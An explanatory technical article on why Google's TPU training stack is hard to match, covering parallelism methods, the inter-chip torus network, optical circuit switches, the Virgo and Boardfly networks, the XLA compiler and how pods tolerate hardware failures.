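# Why Google's TPU training stack is hard for competitors to match

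## What is a TPU training stack, and what would it mean to match it?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. It is an accelerator, a chip that does one kind of work much faster than a general-purpose processor. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells on the open market. The TPU started out as a custom accelerator, which a company designs mainly for its own use. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

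Google's TPU training stack consists of its chips, the network it built to connect thousands of them for training large models, its own compiler for programming them, and the model builders who help design each new generation. Google's engineers argue that the stack works as well as it does because one company controls every part. If they are right, a competitor with an equally good chip would still be far from matching the whole system.

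### Why one model takes thousands of chips

A neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, arranged in large matrices and stacked in layers. Training runs batches of text through those layers and measures the error in the network's predictions. It then computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and starts the next step with a new batch.

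Memory is the first obstacle. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the memory needed at ten bytes per weight under common settings, with two for the weight and eight for the running averages used to adjust it. A TPU v5p, the 2023 generation, has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast main memory mounted beside the chip. That is enough for about 9 billion weights, with no room for data. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which would fill seven chips and part of an eighth before any text was loaded.

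Time is the larger obstacle. Training Llama 3 70B took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, six for each weight for each of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). A single v5p chip at half its peak speed would need about 870 years to do that. Some 18,800 chips would take about 17 days, by the textbook's estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, using more chips is one of the few ways left to keep increasing training compute.

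### Three ways to divide the work

Data parallelism splits each batch across chips that each hold a full copy of the model. With eight sentences and four chips, each chip processes two sentences. Because the chips process different text, they compute different gradients. They must combine these before updating any weights so that the copies stay identical, and they do this with an operation called an all-reduce. If the chips compute gradients of 1, 3, 2 and 6 for the same weight, the all-reduce adds them and leaves the total, 12, on every chip. Each chip then divides the total by four and makes the same change to the weight. In a real run, this happens for billions of weights at every step. Engineers call any joint exchange like this a collective operation.

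A full copy of a 70-billion-weight model does not fit on one chip, so engineers use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a share of the weights and fetches the rest just before using them.

Tensor parallelism divides a layer's matrices among chips. If a matrix has eight columns, two chips can hold four each. Each chip multiplies the same input by its own columns to get half of the output, and the two swap results before continuing. This saves memory, but the swap happens in the middle of the layer, and the chips can do little until it finishes. A data-parallel all-reduce delays the chips less because it can run in the background while they compute something else.

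Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among chips. With 40 layers and four chips, the first chip takes layers 1 to 10, the second takes 11 to 20, and so on, and each chip passes its output to the next. Little data moves between chips, so the method suits clusters with slower links. However, the chip with the last ten layers sits idle until the first output reaches it. Engineers reduce this idle time by sending many small batches through in succession. According to the textbook, pipelining dominates on GPUs and matters less on TPUs, because more TPUs share a fast network.

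Large runs mix these methods, and how far each one stretches depends on the network. For data parallelism the rule is short. In the backward pass, the half of a step that computes gradients, a chip does about four operations per weight for every token it handles. The all-reduce moves about four bytes per weight, however many tokens there were. The fours cancel, and the network keeps up only if

tokens per chip > C / W

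where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and W its network bandwidth in bytes per second. For a v5p that gives about 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the exchange uses all three dimensions of the chip-to-chip network. The 18,800 chips in the Llama example come straight from this: a batch of 16 million tokens, divided by 850. Adding tensor parallelism lowers the minimum to around 100.

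Developers cannot keep escaping the limit by enlarging the batch, because beyond some size the gradients have little noise left and extra text teaches the model little. For a fixed batch, the largest useful number of chips is the batch multiplied by W/C, so the total computing speed that data parallelism can use is the batch multiplied by W, regardless of each chip's speed. With faster chips on the same links, a company could buy fewer chips, but the run would finish no sooner.

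Because no chip can complete an all-reduce until all have contributed, one slow chip delays the rest, and a dead one usually stops the job altogether. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), an account of training at Amazon, describes a GPU that warmed from 50°C to 77°C and dropped its clock from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz, which left every healthy GPU in its group waiting at each exchange. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster by the infrastructure company Lablup.

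### The layers of the stack

Eight layers have to work together before a training step can run on TPUs. From the bottom up:

1. The chip. Every training TPU through Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has two large cores built around units that multiply matrices, plus HBM.
2. The board and rack. Google has put four TPUs on a board in every training generation. From TPU v4, a rack holds 64 of them in a block that Google calls a cube.
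3. The chip-to-chip network, or Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). It links TPUs directly into a pod of up to several thousand, in a grid whose rows close into rings, with optical switches between the racks.
4. The data-centre network, which joins pods to one another. It is far slower per chip: about 6 GB/s for a v5p, against six ICI links of 100 GB/s each. For its newest training chip Google built a dedicated one, Virgo.
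5. The compiler, XLA, which turns a model's program into TPU instructions. Researchers mostly write that program in JAX, Google's Python framework, and can hand-tune critical pieces in a language called Pallas.
6. The runtime, the software that launches the compiled program and coordinates it while it runs. Google's is Pathways, which can spread one job over many pods.
7. The scheduler, which decides which chips each job gets. The set that one job receives is a slice.
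8. The model team, at Google DeepMind, which chooses the model's shape and the way to divide it.

Several of these layers are useful only with the layers next to them. Many processors use caches, which automatically keep recently used data close at hand. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that TPUs leave that job to the compiler, XLA, so a TPU without it would be close to useless. Higher layers also shape lower ones. Google derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of training models with trillions of weights, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*, an April 2026 announcement by Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI and infrastructure.

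### From 2016 to the eighth generation

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016. It handled only inference (running a trained model), and Google said it delivered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs. TPU v2, the company's first training machine, followed a year later. The pod figures below come from Jouppi and colleagues for generations up to Ironwood, and from Vahdat for TPU 8t. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

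| Training generation | Year | Chips per pod | Peak per pod, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | 0.01 (16-bit) |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 0.13 (16-bit) |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 1.1 (16-bit) |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 4.1 (16-bit or 8-bit) |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 21.3 (16-bit), 42.5 (8-bit) |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | 121 (4-bit) |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the number formats change down the table. Formats with fewer bits are faster but less precise. Jouppi and colleagues report a 3,600-fold rise in pod performance from v2 to Ironwood, but that compares 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit; in 16-bit throughout, the rise is about 1,800-fold. Google also advertises nearly three times Ironwood's compute for an 8t pod, but that compares 4-bit arithmetic on the 8t with 8-bit on Ironwood, which has no native 4-bit mode, as the analyst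 firm SemiAnalysis notes. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, write that the 4-bit mode doubles the throughput of the matrix units. On that basis, an 8t pod would reach some 60 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.4 times Ironwood. The 4-bit figure is still meaningful, but Google's engineers told the Hot Chips conference in August that not every function maps to 4-bit arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

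Pod size rose 35-fold between 2017 and 2023 but has grown only 7% since, so the recent gains come from the chip and the networks.

The eighth generation is the first with four systems in one year. In April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t, for large-scale training, and TPU 8i, for inference and the later stages of training. On 9 November it added two more, described in Dotson (2026), *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. TPU 8tx combines the 8t design with AMD host processors and a hardware enclave, for customers who need to keep data secret during processing. TPU 8i Max doubles the compute and memory of 8i. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four as "coming soon" that month, so the generation outside customers could rent was Ironwood.

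### Three claims inside "hard to match"

People who call Google's stack hard to match may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that rivals cannot match a single TPU chip. A buyer could check this with a specification sheet and a few benchmarks, as long as the comparison uses the same number formats. Google's own account is evidence against it. Jouppi and colleagues list six design choices from TPU v2 that other companies' accelerators have since adopted, including matrix units, narrow number formats and HBM. They know of only two features still unique to TPUs, the optical switches and a small core for irregular memory access. Google also does not seem to compete mainly on single-chip performance. TPU 8t reads its HBM more slowly than Ironwood did, at 6,528 GB/s against 7,300, but has twice the chip-to-chip bandwidth.

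A stronger claim is that rivals cannot match the whole system. The test is how long a given model takes to train and how much that costs. Both depend heavily on goodput, the share of a system's time spent making useful progress, which peak exaflops do not measure. Google reports 93% goodput for Gemini 2.5, which it trained across several 8,960-chip pods in more than one data centre. A rival could pass the test with a quite different network and compiler, so the lack of a TPU-like system elsewhere would be weak evidence for the claim.

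The most ambitious claim is that nobody can match the system without owning both the chips and a very large workload to run on them. Jouppi and colleagues argue this on the basis of timing, since engineers inside one organisation can tune models for a new TPU before it ships, while outside developers can start only once the chip is on sale. Vahdat goes further and writes that some gains in energy efficiency "simply cannot be achieved" when separate companies design the host processor and the accelerator. Both arguments come from Google employees, and the one about timing, if correct, establishes a head start. That head start may not be a barrier, because a chip maker without a giant model of its own, or a model developer that buys its chips, might get the same result through close partnership.

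A company can use TPUs without being able to reproduce them. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, some with the chips in their own data centres. A laboratory that trains a good model on rented TPUs has shown that the stack works for others, but it has built none of the hardware and depends on Google for the next generation. Renting may be enough for a company that only wants a trained model, but a long list of satisfied TPU customers would make it harder for Nvidia, or a cloud company with its own chip programme, to compete with Google.

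## How are thousands of TPUs wired into one machine?

Google connects the TPUs within a pod through routers built into the chips. Each TPU's links run straight to neighbouring TPUs, so a chip can send data to a neighbour or pass along data bound for a chip further away. These routers and links make up the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). An ordinary data centre instead connects each server to a switch, a separate box that reads the address on every packet of data and sends it on towards its destination.

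An Ironwood chip has six links, each carrying 100 GB/s in each direction. Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 GB/s per chip, counting both directions. Jouppi and colleagues, in their 2026 review of the TPU generations, count only one direction, as network engineers usually do, which gives 600 GB/s. Some chip makers advertise the two-way total, so figures from different companies can differ by a factor of two for links of the same speed.

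A TPU uses these links to write data directly into another TPU's memory, much as it copies data within its own. It can't read from another TPU's memory. Google's designers chose that restriction for simplicity and left software to make sure the receiving chip is ready.

Each chip has six links however large the pod grows, but a switched network needs more switches as it grows, and eventually more layers of them. *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes TPUs as "dramatically cheaper and simpler to wire together" than GPUs. The drawback is that TPUs far apart can communicate only through the TPUs between them, whereas Nvidia connects GPUs through switch chips so that any GPU in a group can reach any other in one hop.

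### Rings in three dimensions

A TPU's six links connect it to the chips on its left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. A chip at the edge of the grid has no neighbour on one side, so Google connects that link to the chip at the opposite edge, which turns the row into a ring. Engineers call a grid of such rings a torus. In an open row of 16 chips, data may need 15 hops to get from one end to the other. In a ring of 16 it never needs more than eight, because it can go round either way.

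An all-reduce works well on a ring, where each chip sends only to the next one. Suppose the four chips from the earlier example, with gradients of 1, 3, 2 and 6, form a ring. The first chip passes 1 to the second, which adds 3 and passes on 4. The third makes it 6 and the fourth makes it 12, and the total then travels round the ring until every chip has it. To keep all the links busy, each chip cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips, and each piece starts at a different point on the ring. Each chip sends about twice the size of its gradients in total, however long the ring is.

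TPU v2 and v3 connected chips in a two-dimensional torus, with four links per chip. Google wanted four times as many chips in TPU v4 as in v3, and *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) gives two reasons for not using a larger two-dimensional torus. Some of v3's wraparound cables were already too long for copper, and optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones. A larger two-dimensional torus would also have had too little bandwidth between its halves. Cutting a 64×64 torus in half severs 128 links, compared with 512 for a 16×16×16 torus with the same 4,096 chips.

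Google assembles the three-dimensional grid from cubes of 4×4×4 chips. A cube's 64 chips and their 16 host computers fit in one rack. Cubes of 8×8×8 would also have worked, but the 512 chips in each would have filled several racks. Inside the rack, the chips are close enough for electrical links. Each line of four chips needs three links, and a cube has 16 lines in each of three directions, so it has 144 electrical links. In an Ironwood rack, 64 of these are traces on the circuit boards and 80 are copper cables, according to *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025). Another 96 connections, 16 from each of the cube's six faces, leave the rack by optical fibre. Each fibre link joins two faces, so a full pod has 48 optical links per cube, and three-quarters of its links are electrical.

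### Mirrors between the racks

Google runs the fibres from each rack to optical circuit switches (OCSes) rather than directly to other racks. The switches use movable mirrors to join one fibre to another.

To close a ring, the switches must be able to connect the right-hand face of any cube to the left-hand face of the same cube or any other. A mirror can join only fibres that reach the same switch, so Google brings each pair of opposite connections to one switch. A cube has 16 connections on each of its six faces, or 48 pairs in total, and each pair goes to a different switch, so a TPU v4 pod needs 48 switches. Each switch receives one pair from each of the 64 cubes, which takes up 128 ports. Google's switch, called Palomar, has 136 ports, and the other eight are spares for testing and repairs.

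Suppose a job gets two cubes, A and B. At each of the 16 positions on the face, a switch connects A's right side to B's left and B's right side to A's left, forming a ring of eight chips. If the job needs only cube A, the same switches connect A's right side to its own left, forming rings of four chips. The cubes can be anywhere in the hall because the switches alone determine which are neighbours.

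Wired the same way, Ironwood's 144 cubes would need 288 ports per switch, more than Palomar has. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google was then developing a 300-port switch.

Inside Palomar, a small lens at the end of each incoming fibre turns the light into a narrow beam. The beam bounces off a tiny tilting mirror and then a second one on a facing array, and the angles of the two mirrors determine which outgoing fibre it enters. Two cameras photograph the arrays under light at a wavelength that does not interfere with the data, and software uses the pictures to keep each mirror aligned. Google makes 176 mirrors on each array and uses the best 136.

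An ordinary packet switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet, queues the packet if its output port is busy and converts it back into light. Once the mirrors in an optical circuit switch have settled, they reflect everything that enters one fibre into another, so the switch doesn't need to convert signals, read addresses or queue packets. It adds a small, constant delay, while other fabrics can add hundreds of nanoseconds or more at each hop. A whole Palomar draws at most 108 watts. The mirrors reflect light at any data rate, so Google can keep the switches when it installs faster chips.

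This simple design has limits. Each port connects to only one other port at a time, and moving a mirror takes milliseconds, far too long to do between packets. Google can accept these limits because the routers on the TPUs handle individual packets and a training job repeats the same exchanges for weeks. For TPU v4, Google set the mirrors at the start of each job and did not move them until the job ended.

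Google also sends light both ways along each fibre, using a component called a circulator to keep the two directions apart. Without circulators, a TPU v4 pod would have needed 96 switches. Google had to redesign circulators from telecommunications parts, and it built the switch itself because it could not get enough reliable ones from suppliers. By 2023 it had made tens of thousands of them, for its general data-centre networks as well as for TPU pods.

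### What the optical layer costs

Jouppi and colleagues put the optical layer of TPU v4 (its switches, fibres and light-converting modules) at under 5% of the system's capital cost and under 3% of its power. Liu and colleagues found that a pod with optical switches cost 6% more than one with fixed fibres between the racks and used 1% more power. A pod joined by Google's packet-switched data-centre network would have cost 24% more than the fixed design and used 10% more power. These are Google's internal figures for equipment it builds for itself, so they are a poor guide to what another company would pay.

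The 2023 TPU v4 paper also compares the design with InfiniBand, a packet-switched network common in supercomputers. Google's engineers simulated a machine in which ICI joined groups of eight TPUs and InfiniBand joined the groups. The simulated machine needed 568 switches instead of 48. Depending on slice size, an all-reduce ran 1.8 to 2.4 times slower, and an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends different data to every other, ran 1.2 to 2.4 times slower. But communication takes up only part of a training step, and the engineers estimated that the whole job might slow by as little as 10%. A rival with a more conventional network might therefore lose only a modest amount of speed, at least with the models and chips of 2023. The engineers thought the larger loss would be in availability, scale and ease of deployment.

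Google could not use a TPU v3 system until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late part delayed the whole system. With TPU v4, Google put each rack into service as soon as its own 64 chips and cables passed their tests.

### How much data can cross the middle

Bisection bandwidth is the total data rate between two halves of a network, measured across the narrowest cut. In a torus, the narrowest cut crosses the longest dimension. Each ring along that dimension passes through the cut twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. A TPU v4 pod measures 16×16×16, so 16×16 rings cross the cut, and the bisection bandwidth is

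2 × 16 × 16 links × 50 GB/s = 25,600 GB/s,

which is the figure Google publishes.

Ironwood's published bisection bandwidth is 76,800 GB/s. Its 9,216 chips make 144 cubes, and the only block arrangement with that bandwidth is 16×24×24, since 2 × 16 × 24 × 100 = 76,800. The same calculation gives the published 64,000 GB/s for TPU v5p, whose pod dimensions of 16×20×28 are public. In the table, the bandwidths and chip speeds come from Jouppi and colleagues, and the shapes of v3, v4 and v5p come from How To Scale Your Model. The v2 shape was calculated the same way as Ironwood's.

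| Generation | Pod shape | Links across the cut | GB/s per link | Bisection, GB/s | Bisection per chip, GB/s | Chip speed, 16-bit teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 16×16 | 32 | 62 | 1,984 | 7.8 | 46 |
| TPU v3 | 32×32 | 64 | 70 | 4,480 | 4.4 | 123 |
| TPU v4 | 16×16×16 | 512 | 50 | 25,600 | 6.3 | 275 |
| TPU v5p | 16×20×28 | 640 | 100 | 64,000 | 7.1 | 459 |
| Ironwood | 16×24×24 | 768 | 100 | 76,800 | 8.3 | 2,307 |

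Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, a pod's bisection bandwidth grew 39-fold and its number of chips grew 36-fold. Bisection bandwidth per chip has therefore hardly changed in eight years, while each chip has become 50 times faster. Most of that gap opened between v4 and Ironwood, when chip speed rose more than eightfold and bisection bandwidth per chip rose by a third.

Bisection bandwidth matters most for all-to-all exchanges. An all-reduce depends more on how fast each chip can send to its neighbours, which has also lagged behind chip speed. Ironwood is five times as fast as v5p in 16-bit arithmetic, but its links are no faster. The minimum text per chip under data parallelism is proportional to chip speed divided by link speed, so it rises from about 850 tokens on v5p to about 4,300 on Ironwood.

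TPU 8t partly closes this gap. Google doubled the ICI bandwidth, while the chip is probably about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood in 8-bit arithmetic, so the ratio of computing to communication falls by nearly a third. ICI's main achievement is joining a very large number of chips in one network at a low cost per chip, but Google has not increased its bandwidth as fast as the chips' computing speed.

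### Choosing a shape for each job

The mirrors control which cubes are connected, so Google can give each job its own torus. In slices of one cube or more, each side can be any multiple of four chips. To place a 256-chip job on TPU v3, the scheduler had to find 256 idle chips next to one another, but on TPU v4 it can use any four idle cubes. Liu and colleagues report that Google keeps more than 98% of its TPU v4 fleet in use, a higher share than with earlier pods, even though slices can be four times as large.

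A job on 512 chips could use a block of 8×8×8, a slab of 4×8×16 or a long bar of 4×4×32. The best shape depends on how engineers divide the model. Pipeline parallelism, which passes data from one group of chips to the next, suits a long bar. An all-to-all exchange runs fastest on a block, which has the most bandwidth across its middle. Many jobs divide the model in several ways at once, and engineers then give each method its own dimension of the torus so the exchanges run on separate links.

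Jouppi and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an automated search that varied both the slice shape and the way the model was divided across 512 TPU v4 chips. For one language model, a novice user had picked a 4×8×16 slab and split the matrices 16 ways in one direction and 32 in the other. The search found an 8×8×8 block with a 64-by-8 split, which trained 2.3 times as fast. The gain over an expert's configuration was smaller. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, an expert had chosen an 8×8×8 block with eight pipeline stages, and the search found a 4×8×16 slab with 16 stages that ran 1.2 times as fast. Because the search changed the shape and the division of the model together, the experiment doesn't show how much of either gain came from the shape.

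Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on a full pod of 4,096 chips when they compared the best shape for each of three language models with a fixed 16×16×16 block.

| Model size (weights) | Best shape | Speed against 16×16×16 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 8×16×32 | 1.54× |
| 70 billion | 4×4×256 | 3.32× |
| 150 billion | 16×16×16 | 1× |

The 70-billion-weight model ran fastest on a bar, which has one-sixteenth of the block's bisection bandwidth. Only 2 × 4 × 4 links cross the bar's middle, for a total of 1,600 GB/s. The model's training batch was large for its size, so it gained more from spreading the text over many chips than from cutting the matrices finely, and it needed very little bandwidth across the middle. The 150-billion-weight model, with both a large batch and large matrices, made full use of the block. A company with permanently fixed wiring would have to favour one of these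 models over the other.

Google can also twist the torus. In a regular torus, data that leaves the top of a column comes back in at the bottom of the same column. In a twisted one, it comes back in at the bottom of a different column, half the length of the longer side away. The twist shortens the longest trips. It also adds links between the two halves of the slice, because wraparound links that used to stay in one half now lead into the other. It works for slices with one or two sides twice as long as the rest, such as 4×4×8. Engineers twist a slice by changing the mirror settings and the routing tables, without moving any cables.

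In a test where every chip sent large messages to every other chip, the twisted torus carried 1.63 times as much data as a regular one on a 4×4×8 slice and 1.31 times as much on 4×8×8. A whole training job gains less because this kind of communication is only part of its work. On one day in November 2022, users still chose the twisted torus for 86% of the TPU v4 slices whose shape allowed it, which was 28% of all TPU v4 slices.

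Slices smaller than a cube get none of these benefits, because the optical links start at the faces of a full cube. These small slices have no wraparound links, which typically doubles communication time, according to How To Scale Your Model. In the 2022 sample, 29% of slices were smaller than a cube.

### The long way round

The torus is weakest when every chip must communicate with every other. In the worst case, data travels halfway round a ring in each dimension. On an 8×8×16 slice, that is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, and on a full Ironwood pod it is 8 + 12 + 12 = 32. Each hop adds delay and uses capacity on another link.

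Bisection bandwidth limits all-to-all exchanges, because half of what each chip sends must go to the other half of the pod. In an Ironwood pod, the 4,608 chips on one side share 76,800 GB/s toward the other, so each can send at most 33 GB/s in total, although its six links could carry 600 GB/s. The same calculation gives 100 GB/s per chip on an 8×8×8 slice and 200 GB/s on a single cube. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep all-to-all exchanges within small groups of chips.

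Newer models have made this harder. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, any chip may have to send a token to any other. Models that reason at length before answering also make it harder, because they produce their text one token at a time and the chips have to exchange results for each one. A delay of a few microseconds hardly matters in a long training step, but these models repeat it for every token.

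Google responded in April 2026 by dropping the torus for TPU 8i, its inference chip. It named the new network Boardfly. Gupta and Mugazambi describe its three levels:

- Four chips on a board form a ring, with 16 connections leading off the board.
- Eight boards form a group of 32 chips. Copper cables join every board to every other, and this takes up 11 of each board's 16 connections.
- Up to 36 groups form a pod of 1,152 chips, with up to 1,024 active. Optical circuit switches join every group to every other.

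Every group of chips in a TPU 8i pod has a direct link to every other group. With 1,024 chips, the longest path is therefore seven hops, compared with 16 in an 8×8×16 torus. Google says this improves latency by up to 50% for jobs with heavy communication. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference that TPU 8i also does some of the arithmetic for collective operations next to the chip's network links, so the data doesn't have to travel to the main cores and memory.

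Boardfly uses the same kind of optical switch as the torus, so the switches don't tie Google to one network shape. Boardfly has shorter paths but a much smaller pod than TPU 8t, which keeps the torus and joins 9,600 chips. Google has so far judged that high bandwidth between neighbours and a very large pod matter more than short paths for large training runs. That may become less true if models rely more on all-to-all exchanges, and TPU 8t's doubled links only partly offset the torus's longer paths.

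### Virgo, the network between pods

The largest runs need more chips than one pod holds. Until Ironwood, TPUs in different pods communicated over Jupiter, the data-centre network that also carried Google's ordinary traffic. For TPU 8t, Google built a separate network, Virgo, and kept Jupiter for reaching storage and general-purpose computers and for connecting separate sites.

Virgo uses packet switches, unlike the optical layer inside a pod. Each switch has so many ports that two layers can connect the whole fabric. The design is non-blocking, so one half of the chips can send to the other half at full speed. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) report in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that it can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 full pods, with 47 petabits per second of bandwidth between the two halves. They also report 40% lower latency than the previous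 generation when the network is idle, and up to four times the bandwidth per chip.

At four times Ironwood's rate, the network between pods would give each TPU 8t chip 50 GB/s. ICI, which links the chips within a pod, gives each chip about 1,200 GB/s in each direction, or 24 times as much. On Ironwood the ratio was 48. A training run can reduce the traffic between pods by summing gradients in two stages. The chips within each pod first combine their gradients over ICI, leaving each chip with a small share of the pod's total. Each chip then exchanges only that share with its counterparts in other pods.

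At four bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights moves about 4 terabytes per step. Divided among 9,600 chips, that is about 0.4 GB each, which takes about 8 milliseconds at 50 GB/s and would take 33 milliseconds on Ironwood's slower connection. These are best-case times, since any delay on the slower network can delay the whole run.

Google says its JAX and Pathways software can spread one training job over more than a million chips. A single Virgo fabric holds far fewer, so a job that large depends on links between fabrics as well as within them.

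### Why the compiler has to know the wiring

In a torus, unlike a network where all chips are equally far apart, it matters a great deal which chip does which part of the work. Suppose 16 chips need to combine their gradients. If they form one ring of the torus, each message travels one hop. If they are scattered at random over an Ironwood pod, two of them are on average 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 hops apart, and the same exchange uses about 16 times as much link capacity. Each slice has its own links, so other jobs' messages do not slow the exchange, but the job's own messages will slow each other down.

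The compiler, XLA, therefore has to plan the communication along with the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues explain that the shape of the slice determines the routes data takes, and that Google built the library of collective operations into XLA. JAX shows programmers where each processor sits in the grid. On Ironwood, whose chips each contain two dies, JAX gives every die four coordinates: x, y, z and a die number. The two dies in a chip exchange data six times faster than two chips do over one ICI link, so a program that treats all neighbours alike doesn't make full use of its fastest connections.

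The hardware depends on this software in several ways. TPUs can write to one another's memory without permission, so the program has to order the writes safely. The mirrors hold one shape for the whole job, so someone has to choose it in advance. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on TPU v4, an automated system chose the shapes, including the 4×4×256 bar, and how to divide each model. Gupta and Mugazambi write that with Boardfly, XLA handles the new wiring so that customers can run the same model code as before.

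A rival that copied the links, cubes and mirrors would have the same bisection bandwidth. To train models at the same speed, it would also need software to match each model to the wiring. In Google's test, a novice's choice of slice shape and way of dividing the model ran at less than half the speed of the best combination a search found.

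## How does a training run survive broken hardware?

A job needs every chip in its slice to work at the same time. Each group of four TPUs also needs its host, the ordinary computer that feeds them data and launches their programs. Jouppi and colleagues describe the hosts as the main availability problem in a TPU pod in their 2026 review. A TPU v4 pod has 1,024 hosts. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²⁴). If each works 99% of the time, the chance falls to about one in 30,000. For an Ironwood pod, which has 2,304 hosts, the corresponding chances are about 10% and one in 11 billion.

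A cube needs only 16 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time, all 16 work at once 98% of the time, and this falls to 85% if each host works 99% of the time. A large pod will therefore usually contain a few broken cubes and many healthy ones. TPU v3 had fixed cables, so Google could not leave out a broken part and connect the rest, and a large job needed one contiguous block with no failures.

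### Swapping out a cube

When a part fails in a TPU v4 or later pod, Google's software takes the whole cube out of service and picks a healthy one to replace it. Optical switches then connect the replacement to the job's other cubes. This restores the shape of the slice, but the job normally has to reload a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and repeat the work it had done since.

Liu and colleagues calculated how much optical switches raise goodput on TPU v4. They define goodput as the share of a pod's chips that Google can promise to jobs of a given size and deliver 97% of the time. For 1,024-chip jobs, with hosts that work 99.9% of the time, they calculated a goodput of 25% with fixed wiring and 75% with optical switches.

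A simple probability calculation gives the same answers. A fixed pod splits into four blocks of 1,024 chips, and all 256 hosts in a block are working 77% of the time. At least two blocks are fully working 96% of the time, just short of the target, so Google could promise only one. With optical switches, any 48 of the 64 cubes can run three jobs, and a pod with hosts this reliable nearly always has 48 healthy cubes. A fourth job would need all 64. The threefold gap depends partly on the target, since lowering it to 96% would let Google promise two blocks, or 50% of the fixed pod.

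The advantage of optical switches disappears for 64-chip jobs, which fit inside one cube, and matters most when hosts are less reliable. If each host works 99% of the time, a fixed block of 1,024 chips is intact only 8% of the time. Google's two 2023 papers give different figures for the share of the machine that optical switches keep usable for jobs of that size. Liu and colleagues give 50%, and the TPU v4 paper by Jouppi, Kurian and others gives 75%. If only hosts fail, at least 48 of the 64 cubes are healthy about 99% of the time, which fits the higher figure.

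These curves come from models, but Google has also measured availability on pods in service. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) reports that availability on TPU v3 dropped steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips, while on TPU v4 it stayed high up to about 3,200 chips.

Even with optical switches, Google can promise only 50% of a TPU v4 pod to jobs of 2,048 chips, because two such jobs would fill the pod and leave no spares. This explains Ironwood's unusual pod size of 9,216 chips. Four jobs of 2,048 chips take 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, leaving 16 as spares, so Google can promise 89% of the pod to these jobs.

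*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) estimates how often Ironwood's spare cubes are enough. One failed chip or link makes a cube unhealthy, although customers can still run small jobs on the rest of it. By Google's model, at least 130 of a pod's 144 cubes are healthy for 95% of the month, and at least 125 for 99%. Four large jobs need 128 cubes, so there are enough healthy cubes for all four between 95% and 99% of the month. The 130-cube figure implies that each cube is healthy about 93.5% of the time, so on average about nine cubes in a pod are unhealthy.

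Being able to use any cube helps even when nothing is broken, because the scheduler doesn't have to interrupt small jobs as often to clear a contiguous space for a large one. This flexibility also lets Google install a pod rack by rack.

### Running a pod day to day

Zu and colleagues describe four programs that do most of this work on TPU v4. Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, chooses the cubes for a job. Pod Manager turns the mirrors and confirms that the connections work. Each host then runs a short sample workload and checks its hardware readings against set limits. If either test fails, Borg chooses other cubes. Finally, a library called libtpunet maps the links and loads a routing table onto each chip.

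A program called healthd runs on every host and monitors that host's four TPUs, their 24 one-way ICI links and their connections to the host. If it finds a serious fault, Borg stops the job. The job saves a checkpoint if it can, then restarts on healthy cubes. The faulty machine is diagnosed automatically, repaired by a technician if necessary and tested before it returns to service.

On an average day, 0.08% of TPU machines, 0.005% of ICI cables and 0.04% of optical switches fail. In one TPU v4 pod, nearly one machine fails every day and one switch fails about every seven weeks.

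A failed switch is the rarer problem but affects more of the pod. Each switch serves the same link position on every cube, so a replacement cube would have the same broken link. Google instead routes data around it. A packet normally travels along the dimensions of the torus one at a time, in a fixed order. With fault-tolerant routing, it may first take one hop in another direction to avoid the broken link. Google's engineers compute the best detours in advance, and libtpunet loads them when the job starts.

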